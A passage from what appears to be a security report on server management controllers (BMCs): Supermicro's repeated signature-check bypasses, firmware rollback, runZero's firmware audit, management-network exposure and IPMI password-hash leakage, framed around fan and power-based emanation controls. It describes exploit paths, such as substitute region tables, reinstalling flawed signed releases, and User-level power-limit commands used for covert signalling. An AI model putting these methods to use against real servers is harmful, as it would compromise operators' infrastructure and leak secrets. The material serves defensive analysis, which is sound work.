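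Damage from excessive voltage is the least certain effect of CVE-2024-54085. Eclypsium lists it as a possible result, but demonstrated the creation of a new administrator account, not a change in voltage, fan speed or power draw. Chen and Oswald demonstrated the voltage attack on a Supermicro board, but Fischer says that CVE-2024-54085 does not affect Supermicro systems. Whether an administrator session on a MegaRAC server can reach the voltage regulator depends on that server's wiring and on which bus commands its maker left available.

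In all these cases the controller can keep running firmware with a valid signature, because the firmware is working as designed when it obeys an administrator. A signature check confirms who built the code, so even a perfect one would not stop someone who gets past the login from changing an emanation control. Updating the firmware fixes the flaw but does not show whether someone has already used it, so the operator also has to look for unrecognised accounts and compare the settings with their intended values. Without rollback protection, an intruder who still has a working account could bring the flaw back by reinstalling an older signed version.

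Approved firmware should report the changed setting accurately, but an operator has to check while the change is in place. An intruder could restore the old setting after about 17 minutes, the time Guri and colleagues' fan signal would need to send a 256-bit key. An operator who reads the setting once an hour has about a 28% chance of catching such a change, and a lower chance if the intruder knows the schedule. Locks that only an administrator can open have the same problem, because the intruder has administrator access.

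A log would record changes made between readings, and Eclypsium recommends watching BMC logs for new accounts. The BMC would have to send each entry to another machine as soon as it records it, because in most of the products whose commands Moore catalogued, a user one level below Administrator can clear the event log.

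## Supermicro: three rounds of repair to a firmware signature check

An intruder usually has to replace a BMC's firmware to make the BMC give false readings or to keep control of it after the operator has reset every password. The main obstacle is the signature check the BMC makes before installing an update. The firmware in the PMFault experiment had no such check. Supermicro's newer firmware has one, but the company had to repair the check three times between January 2025 and January 2026.

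### What an updater should check

A server maker signs firmware by calculating its hash, a short value that changes if anything in the firmware changes, and signing that hash with a private key. The BMC holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

Ivanov (2025), a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, describes in *Broken Trust* how Supermicro's controllers check the signature on a firmware image. The BMC takes the public key from its own flash chip and the signature from the uploaded image. It then reads a table that divides the image into regions, such as the bootloader (which starts the controller), the kernel (the core of its Linux system) and the ordinary files. It joins the signed regions end to end and hashes the result. If the signature matches that hash, the BMC installs the image.

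The signature check protects the BMC only if the hash covers all the code the BMC will run. The updater must also refuse older versions, because firmware signatures do not normally expire.

A check at installation does not catch code that someone writes to the flash chip by another route, so the controller should check its firmware again at every startup. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* describes a chain of startup checks in one Supermicro product. Code built into the BMC chip verifies a first bootloader, which verifies a second, which verifies the kernel and the remaining files.

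### The error in the design

The table of regions was part of the image being checked, but the updater used it to choose which data to hash before verifying that the table was genuine. The hash also depended on the contents of the signed regions but not on their locations in the flash chip. An attacker could therefore supply a table that pointed the updater to Supermicro's genuine data, while putting altered code where the controller would start. The signature matched, and the BMC installed code that Supermicro had never signed, without the attacker having to break the cryptography or steal the private key.

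Supermicro disclosed this flaw in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237 and credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team, which had also studied MegaRAC. The same bulletin covered two memory-safety errors in the code that reads the image's tables, which could let a malformed image take over the controller during the check. The bulletin listed boards from the X11 to the X14 generation. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that a scan of Binarly's own firmware collection found hundreds of affected products.

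An attacker needed administrator rights on the BMC or the host, or had to persuade an administrator to install the image. The malware that an emanation control is meant to contain has roughly this level of access if the operator has left the host interface open.

At least one Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, avoided the error because its updater has a built-in list of signed regions that an uploaded image cannot change. However, Supermicro had not enabled the startup check that the board's BMC chip supports. Binarly wrote altered firmware to the flash chip with a hardware programmer, and the controller ran it.

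Binarly found that Supermicro's products use several versions of the check. The five signing flaws concern two of them:

| Flaw | Disclosed | Board in Binarly's tests | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | Original design |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | Incomplete repair of CVE-2024-10237 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | Similar error in another version of the check |
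| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | Incomplete repair of CVE-2025-7937 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | Incomplete repair of CVE-2025-6198 |

### Why the first two repairs failed

Supermicro's first repair required the table's regions to begin at approved positions and limited which regions could count as signed. But the updater still did not verify that the table was Supermicro's own. Binarly wrote a substitute table that met the new rules, and the X12STW-F accepted an image with an altered bootloader. According to *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, Binarly reported this on 29 May 2025 and Supermicro confirmed it on 21 July. Supermicro disclosed it in September as CVE-2025-7937.

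Binarly found CVE-2025-6198 while examining the X13SEM-F, which ran the signature check inside OP-TEE, a small operating system isolated from the controller's main Linux system. The isolation protected the checking code from interference, but the code still looked for the table in a fixed place and accepted whatever regions the table listed. Binarly altered part of the kernel, and the board installed and ran the altered kernel. Supermicro's first bulletin had listed this board as fixed in an earlier firmware version than the one Binarly tested.

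The September 2025 repairs added the same two rules to both boards. The table had to be in its expected place, and one of its entries had to cover that place. Ivanov thinks the rules for the X12STW-F were meant to keep out substitute tables. But the entry did not have to cover the whole table, and on the X12STW-F it did not have to count as signed, so a substitute could still be left out of the hash. Supermicro had also removed the first repair's rules from the X12STW-F. Binarly reported both bypasses on 16 October, 29 days after Supermicro's announcement.

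An attacker could still bypass the signature check on an X12STW-F until the third repair in January 2026, even if the owner had installed each of these updates promptly.

### Altered code under a root of trust

According to Supermicro's documentation, the X13SEM-F has a root of trust for its BMC firmware. Binarly's altered kernel ran on the board whether or not the feature was enabled. Ivanov attributes this to the board checking only the bootloaders at startup, which left the update check as the kernel's only protection.

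An altered kernel controls every program on the BMC, including the one that drives the fans, and it would survive a restart.

Binarly and Supermicro had already disagreed about this root of trust. In 2024, Binarly found that firmware for the R12SPD-R and 25 other products, including the X13SEM-F, accepted a signing key named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Anyone who obtained the matching private key could sign firmware that these checks would accept. Binarly had the R12SPD-R's firmware image but not the device, and it had seen no sign that the private key had leaked.

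Supermicro declined the report in July 2024. According to Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, in The Hacker News (2025), Supermicro said the discovery had no impact because the hardware root of trust authenticates the key. CVE-2025-6198 weakens that argument by showing that the further checks Supermicro relied on could also fail, but it does not prove that the test key is exploitable.

### The repair of January 2026

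Ivanov (2026) reviewed the third repair in *Have you patched?* and judged it sound. On the X12STW-F, the table that the updater reads must now be the one in the signed data, with a fixed position and size. Replacing it changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. On the X13SEM-F, the regions can start at only two positions. As a result, nobody can change the table, bootloader, kernel or files without changing the hash.

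Ivanov concludes that this blocks any attack based on rearranging regions. The argument is convincing for these two boards because the repair ties the table to the signature, whereas the earlier repairs only limited what a substitute table could look like. Supermicro lists about 120 boards and chassis modules as affected by the last two flaws, including the H13DSG-OM, which carries AMD's MI300X AI accelerators. Ivanov's conclusion applies to the other affected products only if they have the same corrected code.

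Operators may also have trouble working out what to install. Some boards need a transition version before the final one. At least eight boards, including the X12SPTT, are on Supermicro's January 2025 and January 2026 lists but not its September 2025 list, and Supermicro does not explain the gap in its bulletins.

On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro put the new rules in an ordinary library on the controller's Linux system instead of in OP-TEE, where the rest of the check runs. Ivanov could not tell why. OP-TEE is a protected environment, so code in it should keep working correctly even if an attacker has full rights on the main system. The new rules lack that protection, so an attacker with root on the BMC could potentially bypass them and leave only the older check, which Binarly had already defeated. The rules still stop someone who has only an administrator login.

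Later flaws have narrowed the difference between an administrator login and control of the BMC's operating system. The security team at CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, found that a BMC administrator could run commands on the controller through its email settings (CVE-2026-3820). Supermicro lists 23 affected boards, 22 of which are also on its list for CVE-2025-12007. (The bulletin lists the boards under the heading CVE-2025-12006, apparently by mistake.) The bulletin does not state whether the commands run as root, and nobody has published an attack that combines this flaw with CVE-2025-12007.

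Lutra Security's *Supermicro SMASH service contain an Arbitrary code execution issue* (2026) describes a July 2026 flaw in two other boards, the X14DBG-DAP and X14DBI. The flaw lets a logged-in user with few privileges run code on the BMC, so an attacker may not need an administrator account.

### Rollback and signing keys

Repairing an updater does little if an attacker can reinstall the unrepaired version. Binarly reports in its advisory on CVE-2025-12007, also titled *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, that an X13SEM-F board with the September 2025 repair accepted the older version that contained CVE-2025-6198.

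The usual protection is a version counter in hardware. The maker gives each release a security version number and includes it in the signed data. The device stores the lowest number it will accept in fuses or similar memory, where each bit can change only once. After a successful update, the device raises the stored number and then rejects any image with a lower one, even if its signature is valid. If the root of trust compares the numbers at every startup, the protection also works against someone who writes an old image directly to the flash chip.

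Such a counter prevents an operator from going back to the previous release if the new one is faulty. The memory can also record only a limited number of increases, so makers have a reason to raise the number only when a release fixes a serious flaw.

Ivanov found that both test boards refused older images after the January 2026 repair because of the images' layout, not because of a counter or their version number. The new rules allow regions only at approved positions, and the older releases he tried happened to have some regions elsewhere. On the X12STW-F, for example, Supermicro moved the kernel in the repaired version.

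If the updater itself is intact, this protection blocks the old releases as well as a counter would, but it does not cover newer ones. Any release since January 2026 that keeps the approved layout should pass, even if Supermicro has since found a flaw in it. CVE-2026-3820, a flaw in the email settings, may already be an example. For the B4SA1-CPU board, Supermicro repaired the signature check in version 01.06.10 and the email flaw in version 01.08.11. Unless Supermicro has added a separate version check, an intruder could probably reinstall 01.06.10 and bring the email flaw back.

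Supermicro could also have blocked the old releases by replacing the signing key (key rotation). Once the BMC's firmware no longer contains the old public key, the BMC rejects every image signed with the old private key, regardless of its layout. Ivanov found that the latest firmware for both boards contains the same public key as earlier versions. The flawed releases therefore still have valid signatures, and only the layout rules block them. On the X13SEM-F, an attacker with root on the controller might bypass those rules.

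Rotating the signing key requires an intermediate firmware release, because a BMC running old firmware accepts only updates signed with the old key. The maker has to sign this release with the old key, include the new key in it, and sign all later releases with the new key. Supermicro's transition versions could have served this purpose, but the bulletin does not state what they are for, and the key had not changed on the boards that Ivanov examined.

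Reusing one key for many products also increases the damage if that key leaks. Matrosov recommends, at minimum, a separate key for each product line. In July 2024, Supermicro said it had fixed a related BIOS problem, in which some products' startup checks depended on insecure keys that AMI had supplied only as an example.

Rollback can also undo repairs in other parts of the same servers. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in the security processor inside AMD's server chips that AMD patched in 2024. Someone with physical access could bring the flaw back by installing firmware from before the patch. Supermicro issued BIOS updates for three generations of boards to address the problem.

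### Supermicro's position

Supermicro said in its bulletins of January 2025, September 2025 and January 2026 that it knew of no malicious use of the signing flaws. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), the public record for CVE-2025-12007, includes a CISA assessment that also lists no exploitation. This is somewhat reassuring, but altered BMC firmware can be hard to notice, as the iLOBleed implant was.

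Supermicro rates the severity of both September flaws at 7.2 out of 10, and its January 2026 bulletin gives the next two the same score. The score takes into account that the attacker needs high privileges. CISA calculated 8.4 for CVE-2025-12007, assuming that the attacker works from the machine itself and needs no privileges beforehand. The lower score makes sense for a well-isolated controller with few administrators, but less for a server whose host software can act as a BMC administrator.

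Supermicro's security page lists signed firmware, a silicon root of trust and anti-rollback among the features of its X12, X13 and X14 products and their AMD equivalents, but notes that some features may not apply to every product. In Binarly's tests, the X12STL-F had the hardware for a root of trust but not the setting to enable it, and the X13SEM-F accepted a firmware downgrade, which anti-rollback is meant to prevent. A buyer who depends on one of these features therefore has to confirm that it works on the particular board and firmware version.

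### A flaw in IBM's updater

An updater can also have flaws unrelated to which regions it hashes. On 15 August 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-18849, a path traversal flaw in the OpenBMC firmware of its Power10 servers. The software did not properly confine file names to the folder where they belong, so an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could, under specific conditions, use the update process to run code on the controller. IBM fixed the flaw in version FW1060.81 for eight server models.

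The IBM flaw requires much the same access as the Supermicro flaws and could have much the same result. IBM does not say in its bulletin whether the attacker's image would first have to pass a signature check, so the flaw is not evidence that IBM's signatures fail. It is closer to the two memory-safety errors that Supermicro disclosed in January 2025, because IBM's updater, like Supermicro's, mishandled input that an administrator could supply. Lutra Security's *This Power System Buffer Overflow* (2026) describes another memory error, published the same week, in the updater for a different IBM service processor.

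### What a signature protects in a fan table

A firmware signature protects a fan table only if the signed region includes it. BMCs normally keep settings in a separate area that administrators can change, which the signature cannot cover because any change would make the check fail. In the X12 image whose regions Binarly listed, the areas named for non-volatile memory, where such settings would normally go, are unsigned. A fan speed or power limit stored there could be set to any value and the firmware would still pass the signature check. Some BMCs also restore settings from unsigned archives.

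A maker could instead build a flat fan table into the signed files and have the control program ignore any saved value. An administrator could then no longer change the speed with an ordinary command, and neither could the operator, because only the maker can sign a new image. A data centre that wanted 7,000 rpm instead of 6,000 would have to ask the maker for a new release and install it on every node. This could also work for a power limit that the BMC sets, but not for one that the processor takes from BIOS settings, which are outside the BMC's firmware.

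The security of a built-in table depends on the update check. Until the third repair, an attacker with administrator rights on one of the affected Supermicro boards could have replaced both the table and the program that reads it. Nobody has published a firmware image that does this. Binarly showed that altered bootloaders and kernels would run, but did not change the fan control or try to send a signal.

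Rollback is a problem for a built-in fan table even when no release has a security flaw. Suppose the maker's first release lets the fans follow the temperature and the second holds them at one speed. Both have valid signatures, so reinstalling the first removes the emanation control. A hardware counter would prevent this only if the maker raised the security version number for the second release, and it would have little reason to do that unless it regarded the fan table as a security feature.

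## The 2026 runZero survey: bypassed logins and commands that reach power limits

An attacker already needed administrator rights to use the Supermicro signing flaws. In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the network security company runZero, presented an audit of management firmware from dozens of makers. The audit found several ways to get administrator rights without a password. It also found that the firmware of some AMD servers lists commands for changing processor power limits as open to accounts with privileges well below Administrator.

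### How the audit worked

Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and decompiled many of the programs in them, translating machine code back into something close to source code. Language models then searched the decompiled code for errors. Between 1 July and 2 August, the work used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that such models process. Half of the tokens went to measuring how common the flaws were on real networks, and 6% went to developing exploits.

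In one comparison, eight models analyzed the same part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware, and Moore's team checked the answers against the code line by line. All eight found six of the twelve tracked problems. Only one found that the controller does not tie a session to the address that opened it. Moore filtered out false leads by checking whether the models agreed, but a strict version of that filter would have discarded this finding.

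The team had raised 620 leads by 11 July, and the audit ended with 123 confirmed findings, of which Moore rated 9 critical and 14 high. He drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. The findings cover 31 vendors. Some of these, such as Eaton and Lantronix, are better known for power equipment and remote consoles than for servers, so not all 123 findings are BMC flaws.

The evidence for a "confirmed" finding also varies. Moore emulated individual programs from 69 firmware images and six complete images. He tested nine physical servers, from only two vendors. For the other vendors, the findings are based on decompiled code, emulation or scans of devices in use.

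### What an attacker can do without a login

Most of the findings require a valid login. The exceptions include four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that take an attacker from no password to an Administrator session. Moore groups the main defects into seven classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Login needed |
|---|---|---|
| State confusion in IPMI login | The controller accepts login messages in the wrong order or misreads their contents | No |
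| Validation chosen by the client | The sender can switch off the checks on its own messages | No, but another user's session must be open |
| Hard-coded keys and credentials | Every unit of a product shares a key that anyone can extract from its firmware | No, if the key works as a credential |
| Errors in length calculations | A false length makes the controller overwrite its own memory | No, in Moore's main examples |
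| Command injection | The controller runs text from a request as a command | Usually |
| Injection in newer web interfaces | Text from a request changes a database query | Yes, in Moore's examples |
| Denial of service | The controller stops responding | Not stated |

An IPMI login follows a fixed order: the client and the controller agree on security settings, the client names a user, and the client proves it knows that user's password. Moore found some controllers that opened a session even when a step was missing, and others that checked the proof against a fixed value instead of the password. According to TechSpot, errors in this exchange affect HPE's iLO, Supermicro's controllers, OpenBMC, and OpenBMC-based products from H3C and NVIDIA.

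The second class affects sessions that are already open. At login, the two sides normally agree to authenticate and encrypt what follows. But in three vendors' firmware, the controller uses each message's own header to decide whether to check that message, so it accepts a forged command if the header indicates that no checks are needed. The forged command has the privileges of the session it imitates. A monitoring system that regularly polls a server's sensors could supply such a session. One vendor's firmware uses predictable session numbers, while for the other two an attacker would have to see some of the traffic.

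The most serious length error is in the SSH service (a text-based remote login) on HPE's controllers. It lets an attacker run code on the controller before logging in, which Moore confirmed on a physical iLO 4. He then used that access to retrieve the factory-set administrator password. By guessing passwords offline, he also found 694 HPE controllers in service that still used their factory password. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4, so updating had not removed the weakness.

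Moore first recommends turning off IPMI where the server allows it and using only Redfish. This would block the attacks on the IPMI login, but Moore also lists five flaws in Redfish and other web services. One lets an attacker run commands as root without logging in. The MegaRAC flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 was also in Redfish.

### Power limits at the User level

As with MegaRAC, an attacker who gets an Administrator session can use the ordinary management functions to change a setting that limits fan, clock or power signals. On some AMD servers, an account with far fewer privileges might be enough to change the processor's limits.

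IPMI gives each account one of four main privilege levels: Callback, User, Operator or Administrator. Ordinary accounts normally have at least User, which is enough to read sensors. A table in the BMC firmware lists the minimum level for each command. Manufacturers usually require Administrator for account management, firmware updates and their own additions to IPMI.

AMD's server processors have a separate management link to the BMC, called the Advanced Platform Management Link (APML). Moore found that six vendors' firmware has a group of 20 commands for this link, all registered at User. Twelve read values from the processor, one returns a version number, and seven write. The values that a client can write include:

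- the limit on the processor's performance state, and so on its frequency;
- the power limit;
- the thermal controls;
- the throttle that slows access to memory.

The other three write commands reach error-handling registers and the link's own registers. For at least one of these commands, the firmware passes on any register number and value the client sends.

If an operator has capped the clock or power draw to control emanations, an intruder could use these settings to remove the cap and give malware on the host a wider range to signal with. The intruder could also create a signal by changing the limit repeatedly while the host does steady work. Moving a busy processor from 3.0 to 2.4 GHz would cut its switching power by 20% at the same voltage, and by more if the voltage also fell. An idle processor would show little change because it is already below the limit. Nobody has published an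 experiment that sends data this way, or measured how quickly a BMC could switch these limits.

Moore warns that a device may not enforce the level registered in its firmware table, and that finding the enforced level takes a separate measurement. For instance, the code behind a command may make its own check, or the maker may have disabled the command on a particular model. Similarly, some controllers advertise a login with an empty username but may grant it no rights, so Moore's scanner, OOBscan, has an optional test that opens a session and checks what rights the session has.

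Moore's evidence is that six vendors' tables would allow a User account to change a power limit. He does not report testing this on a running server. An operator could check one server model by creating a User account on a test machine and trying to change a limit with it.

If these servers do enforce the registered level, the common precaution of giving a monitoring system a User account so that it can only read sensors would fail, because the account could also change the processor's limits. If the controller also accepts forged messages, an attacker could change those limits through the monitoring system's open session without knowing its password.

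Other commands in Moore's inventory reach power hardware by different routes. The inventory covers 1,294 distinct commands from 19 vendors, and 17 of them include a function that relays raw messages to devices on the server's internal buses. Chen and Oswald used a function of this kind to command a voltage regulator. Moore lists power supplies and power-management chips among the devices the function can reach, though which ones depends on each board's wiring. On Supermicro's H13 boards, commands can also reach the unit that manages power inside AMD processors. Some firmware for Intel processors can relay messages to the processor's configuration registers.

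### Host commands run as Administrator

Moore found that OpenBMC treats all host commands as coming from an Administrator and leaves its filter for them off by default. The registered privilege level therefore makes no difference for these commands.

Some startup firmware locks the processor's power-limit registers, but malware could potentially bypass that lock on an AMD server whose BMC has the power commands and treats the host as an Administrator. The malware could send the BMC a command to change the limit over its separate management link to the processor. The lock might still hold, depending on how the processor combines limits set through the registers and the link. No published test covers this case.

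Moore recommends disabling the host interface and blocking the drivers that host software uses to reach it. Blocking a driver helps against ordinary users, but malware with root on the host can usually load the driver again. To protect an emanation control, the operator has to close or filter the channel on the BMC's side. A filter has to block the power commands and the raw bus relay, because malware could use either to bypass the control.

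### A configuration file that adds code

Administrators can save a BMC's configuration to a file and restore it later, for example after replacing a board. Moore found a controller that restores such a file without checking who made it (CVE-2026-65221). The file is unsigned, and the controller calculates a checksum but ignores the result. Moore's second talk, at the DEF CON security conference, links the technique to Supermicro. Several layers of encoding and encryption hide the contents of a Supermicro file, but all the keys are in the firmware image.

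Besides changing settings, an altered configuration file can add a program that the controller runs as root every time it starts. Moore demonstrated this on about four generations of hardware and found that a reset does not remove the program. He rates the flaw as medium severity. An attacker needs an administrator login to restore a configuration, but could get one through the login flaws found in the same audit.

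The firmware's signature stays valid because it does not cover the settings area. At startup, the verified software reads that area and runs the program the attacker left there, which gives unsigned code full control of the BMC.

Such a program could vary the speed of pinned fans while the controller reports the approved value. Altered firmware could do the same, but running the program would not require the attacker to defeat the update check that Supermicro repaired three times. Moore did not try to change a fan speed this way.

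The manufacturer cannot sign these files in advance because operators create them. The controller could add an authentication code using its own secret key, but then a file saved on one server would not load on another, and large operators often want to copy one configuration to many machines. A less restrictive fix is to treat the file as data and accept only known settings with permitted values. This would block added programs, but an administrator could still restore a different fan table because the function is meant to change settings.

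Moore also found weak checks on firmware updates. One vendor's update process appeared to use only a checksum. Another read its verification key from a file that a user could replace, so an attacker could supply both the altered firmware and the key used to verify it. In a third, a malformed image could corrupt the controller's memory during the check. TechSpot names Supermicro, H3C and Dell as the makers with flaws of this general kind.

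### How far the attacks reached

Moore aimed to run code on the host, starting without a login. By chaining flaws, he often gained administrator or root rights on the BMC. Replacing the firmware was harder, and reaching the host was harder still. When current firmware blocked him, he sometimes forced the controller to install an older release.

The host was easiest to reach on HPE's servers, where, according to Moore, a driver that connects the host to the iLO controller allows full reading and writing of host memory. Reaching it was harder from controllers built on ASPEED chips. On the two older generations, the BMC could reach only the first 4 GB of host memory, and the host's IOMMU, which restricts the memory each device can use, could still block it. On the newer AST2600, the BMC could write to host memory but not read it. When he spoke, Moore had not yet achieved host code execution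 by this route on Supermicro's ASPEED-based servers, but he described it as very close.

He also kept write-ups of 396 failed experiments. Four sets of tests that sent malformed input to controllers before login caused no crashes. Moore ruled out some apparent flaws late in the process. Of five examples, three had already become draft advisories, and he had sent two to a vendor with caveats. The vendors' own analysis may therefore rule out some of the 35 drafts.

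The limits on reaching the host from the BMC do little to protect an emanation control, because an attacker with rights on the BMC alone can change a fan speed or a power limit. They do more to protect the secret that the attacker wants to send. An attacker who cannot read host memory from the BMC also needs malware on the host, or has to restart the server from a disk image that the BMC supplies, which is much easier to notice.

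### Disclosure and repairs by late 2026

Little has been published about fixes. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, described the flaws as "largely unpatched" on 10 August and reported that some affected machines hold a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware. Moore left the section on individual flaws out of his DEF CON slides while vendors caught up on disclosure. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families: OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. In December 2026, the page still described technical details as forthcoming and included no patches or vendor responses.

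The OpenBMC flaws became public sooner, on 15 September 2026, when Moore's company disclosed critical authentication-bypass and privilege-escalation flaws in OpenBMC implementations of IPMI. OOBscan checks for two OpenBMC flaws of this sort. In one, the controller can verify a login against a default value instead of the user's password. In the other, a login message can reassign a session that is already open.

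OpenBMC has had a similar flaw before. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-39296* (2021), an entry in a Spanish government-backed vulnerability database, describes a flaw in version 2.9 that let an attacker bypass the IPMI login and take full control. It received the maximum severity score, 10.0. Moore confirmed that the fixes for that flaw are still in the code, so the 2026 findings are new errors in the same part of the system.

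Each maker has to merge OpenBMC fixes into its own version, as with AMI's firmware. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* examines flaws in the main project and in the IBM, Intel and Supermicro versions, and finds them hard to track across so many versions. There does not appear to be a public list of which makers have adopted fixes for the September flaws.

In 2026, IBM published clearer information about other flaws in its OpenBMC firmware. One, CVE-2026-7868, let a user with a read-only account become an administrator through the BMC's web interface. An operator might create such an account for an auditor to check an emanation control, and anyone using it could have changed that control. IBM scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and directed owners of affected Power11 servers to version FW1110.30 or newer. Another, CVE-2026-7254, let anyone on the network disrupt the web interface without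 logging in. This could stop an operator from reading back a setting, though it would not change one. IBM fixed it in FW1110.20.

Known flaws also remain a problem. Moore's team removed 45 leads from the audit because the vulnerabilities they pointed to already had public entries. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a known flaw that the team encountered in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware, through which a user could gain root rights on the controller.

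Until manufacturers release fixes, runZero advises operators to restrict BMC access to trusted addresses and monitor any management routes that remain open, but neither measure closes the host interface.

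## Out-of-band management networks: the separation intended and the exposure measured

runZero's advice to restrict BMC access to trusted addresses depends on a separate out-of-band management network. Such a network keeps outsiders away from a BMC's login page, and so from the fan, clock and power settings behind it. In practice the separation is often incomplete, and it does little against an attacker who is already inside.

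### The intended design

In the standard design, each BMC has its own Ethernet port, connected to a switch that carries only management traffic. The BMCs' addresses are in a range that the servers' ordinary network cannot reach. To reach a BMC, an administrator first logs in to a gateway, such as a VPN or a bastion host (a hardened machine that is the only way in). The switches let each BMC exchange traffic with the gateway but not with other BMCs, so an intruder who takes over one controller cannot move directly to another.

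Cloudflare says its out-of-band networks are closed to the outside world and that each is accessible only within its own data centre.

Keeping BMCs apart from each other takes the most work. Where the network layout allows it, Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN, a virtual network that a switch keeps separate from others on the same hardware. Ethernet's standard VLAN tag has only 4,094 usable numbers, so a site with tens of thousands of nodes would have to reuse them on separate switches. It could also use port isolation, a switch feature that stops neighbouring ports from exchanging traffic.

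### How the separation erodes

Many BMCs can share the host's network port. The BMC's traffic then goes through the host's network card, so both machines use the same cable, switch port and access rules. The people who wrote those rules were usually considering only the server.

The same hardware often supports both a shared and a dedicated port, and an IPMI command can switch between them. According to Moore, the command requires Administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers, but only Operator rights on Huawei servers. If the BMC treats the host as an Administrator, malware on the host might move the BMC onto the server network, even if the operator has cabled a dedicated port. Moore does not report trying this. An operator could watch for such a move at the network switches, where the BMC's MAC address would appear on a port meant for the server.

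Both arrangements also include a network link inside the chassis that connects the host and the BMC without passing through a switch, so firewalls and VLANs have no effect on it. Host software could use such a link to reach the AMI flaw that attackers exploited in 2025. Moore describes another internal route, the bus that the BMC uses to manage components such as network cards and power supplies. The BMC does not authenticate these components, so a counterfeit part or a network card with compromised firmware could send it malformed data.

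Through these links, the BMC could bridge two networks that the operator believes are separate. Malware with root on one server could take over that server's BMC from inside, then use its management port to attack other BMCs. runZero warns that the flaws its audit found may let attackers bypass network segmentation. If all the BMCs are on one segment, every machine on it can reach any flaw that needs no login. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting access to a whole fleet.

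A flat segment also weakens emanation controls on well-protected servers. Malware that cannot unpin the fans of the server holding a secret could pass the secret to another server whose BMC it has taken over, then signal with that server's fans.

An intruder on a flat segment could also impersonate a BMC. Moore counted 13,669 devices whose web certificates use a private key that anyone can extract from published firmware. An intruder who has such a key and can redirect traffic could falsely report that the fans are still running at 6,000 revolutions per minute.

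### Provisioning software that can command every node

Large operators manage BMCs with provisioning software that has a BMC login for every node. It uses these logins to restart machines, install operating systems and prepare machines for their next users. The gateway has to let this software through, so anyone who controls the software can also get past the gateway.

A flaw in Ironic (CVE-2026-54423), disclosed in July 2026, gave some users more of this control than intended. Ironic is the part of OpenStack, an open-source system for running clouds, that manages physical servers. It can relay raw IPMI commands to a BMC, and one of its interfaces limits this function to system administrators. But according to OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), users with permission to deploy a server could include raw commands among the deployment steps, and users who could start cleaning or servicing jobs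 with steps they chose could do the same.

Such a user needed neither a BMC password nor a route to the management network, because Ironic had both. Raw commands are a particular problem for emanation controls because they can include manufacturers' own commands for setting power limits and, on many servers, commands that the BMC relays to devices on internal buses. What a user could change would depend on the board and on the rights of Ironic's account. The commands went only to the server being deployed or serviced, but a user with access to many servers could repeat the attack on each. OpenStack does not mention any attacks.

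OpenStack's patches forbid raw commands in certain provisioning methods. OpenStack warns that this may disrupt clouds that rely on those commands, which gives some operators a reason to delay. It patched three stable releases, but operators on its intermediate bugfix branches must get the fix from the source code because OpenStack will not publish new releases from those branches.

A less privileged BMC account would limit the damage from flaws like this one. Moore found that the firmware of nearly all the products he compared lists restarting a server and choosing its boot disk as Operator commands, so provisioning software may not need Administrator rights for routine work. An Operator account would still not protect processor power limits on the AMD servers whose firmware lists the commands for setting them at User level.

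### Password data before login

Even an attacker with no account on any of these systems can get useful data from many BMCs. The cause is CVE-2013-4786, a flaw in the IPMI 2.0 standard itself. When a client names a user, the BMC replies with

h = HMAC(K, m),

where K is the user's password, m is a set of values that the client already knows, and HMAC is a function that mixes the two into a short code. The code lets a genuine client confirm that the BMC knows the password. An attacker can instead calculate it for one guessed password after another until the result matches.

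The attacker guesses passwords on other computers, so the BMC records no failed logins and locks no account. Manufacturers cannot fix this and still follow the standard. The BMC also has to store the password in recoverable form, because it needs the password itself to calculate the code. A recovered password may give access to more than IPMI. Plumb (2026) notes in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that IPMI, Redfish and the BMC's web page often share the same credentials.

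On 6 May 2026, the data centre security company Lava measured the flaw's reach using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI from the public internet, and 24,650 of them (66.9%) returned the password-derived code before login, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). BTW Media points out that the total counts addresses on one day, not servers, companies or data centres, and that a returned code does not mean someone broke into the BMC.

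Lava judged that about a third of the captured codes could be recovered using public password lists or predictable factory formats. On 2,340 of the exposed addresses, a named account such as "root" had a password from a public list. On 6,240, an account with an empty username had a weak password. Moore cites a 2013 census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers. Public exposure has therefore probably fallen, although the two counts may not have used the same method.

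Two of the exposed systems belonged to an unnamed US company that rents out physical GPU servers. They were at adjacent addresses and had current Supermicro X13DEM boards. The company's published policy allowed outsiders to test its internet-facing systems, so Lava tried to recover both servers' passwords and succeeded. Each password matched the format that Supermicro prints on a sticker on the chassis. Lava did not log in. It told the company the same day, and the company closed the exposure. Two servers are too few to estimate how common such exposure is among GPU providers, but they show that it can happen at a business whose customers are likely to run AI workloads.

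Each Supermicro server has a unique factory password of ten capital letters. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, which Lava estimates eight GPUs could try in about an hour. Sixteen random capital letters would take the same GPUs roughly 35,000 years. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters on future hardware, and repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup.

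### runZero's public and internal samples

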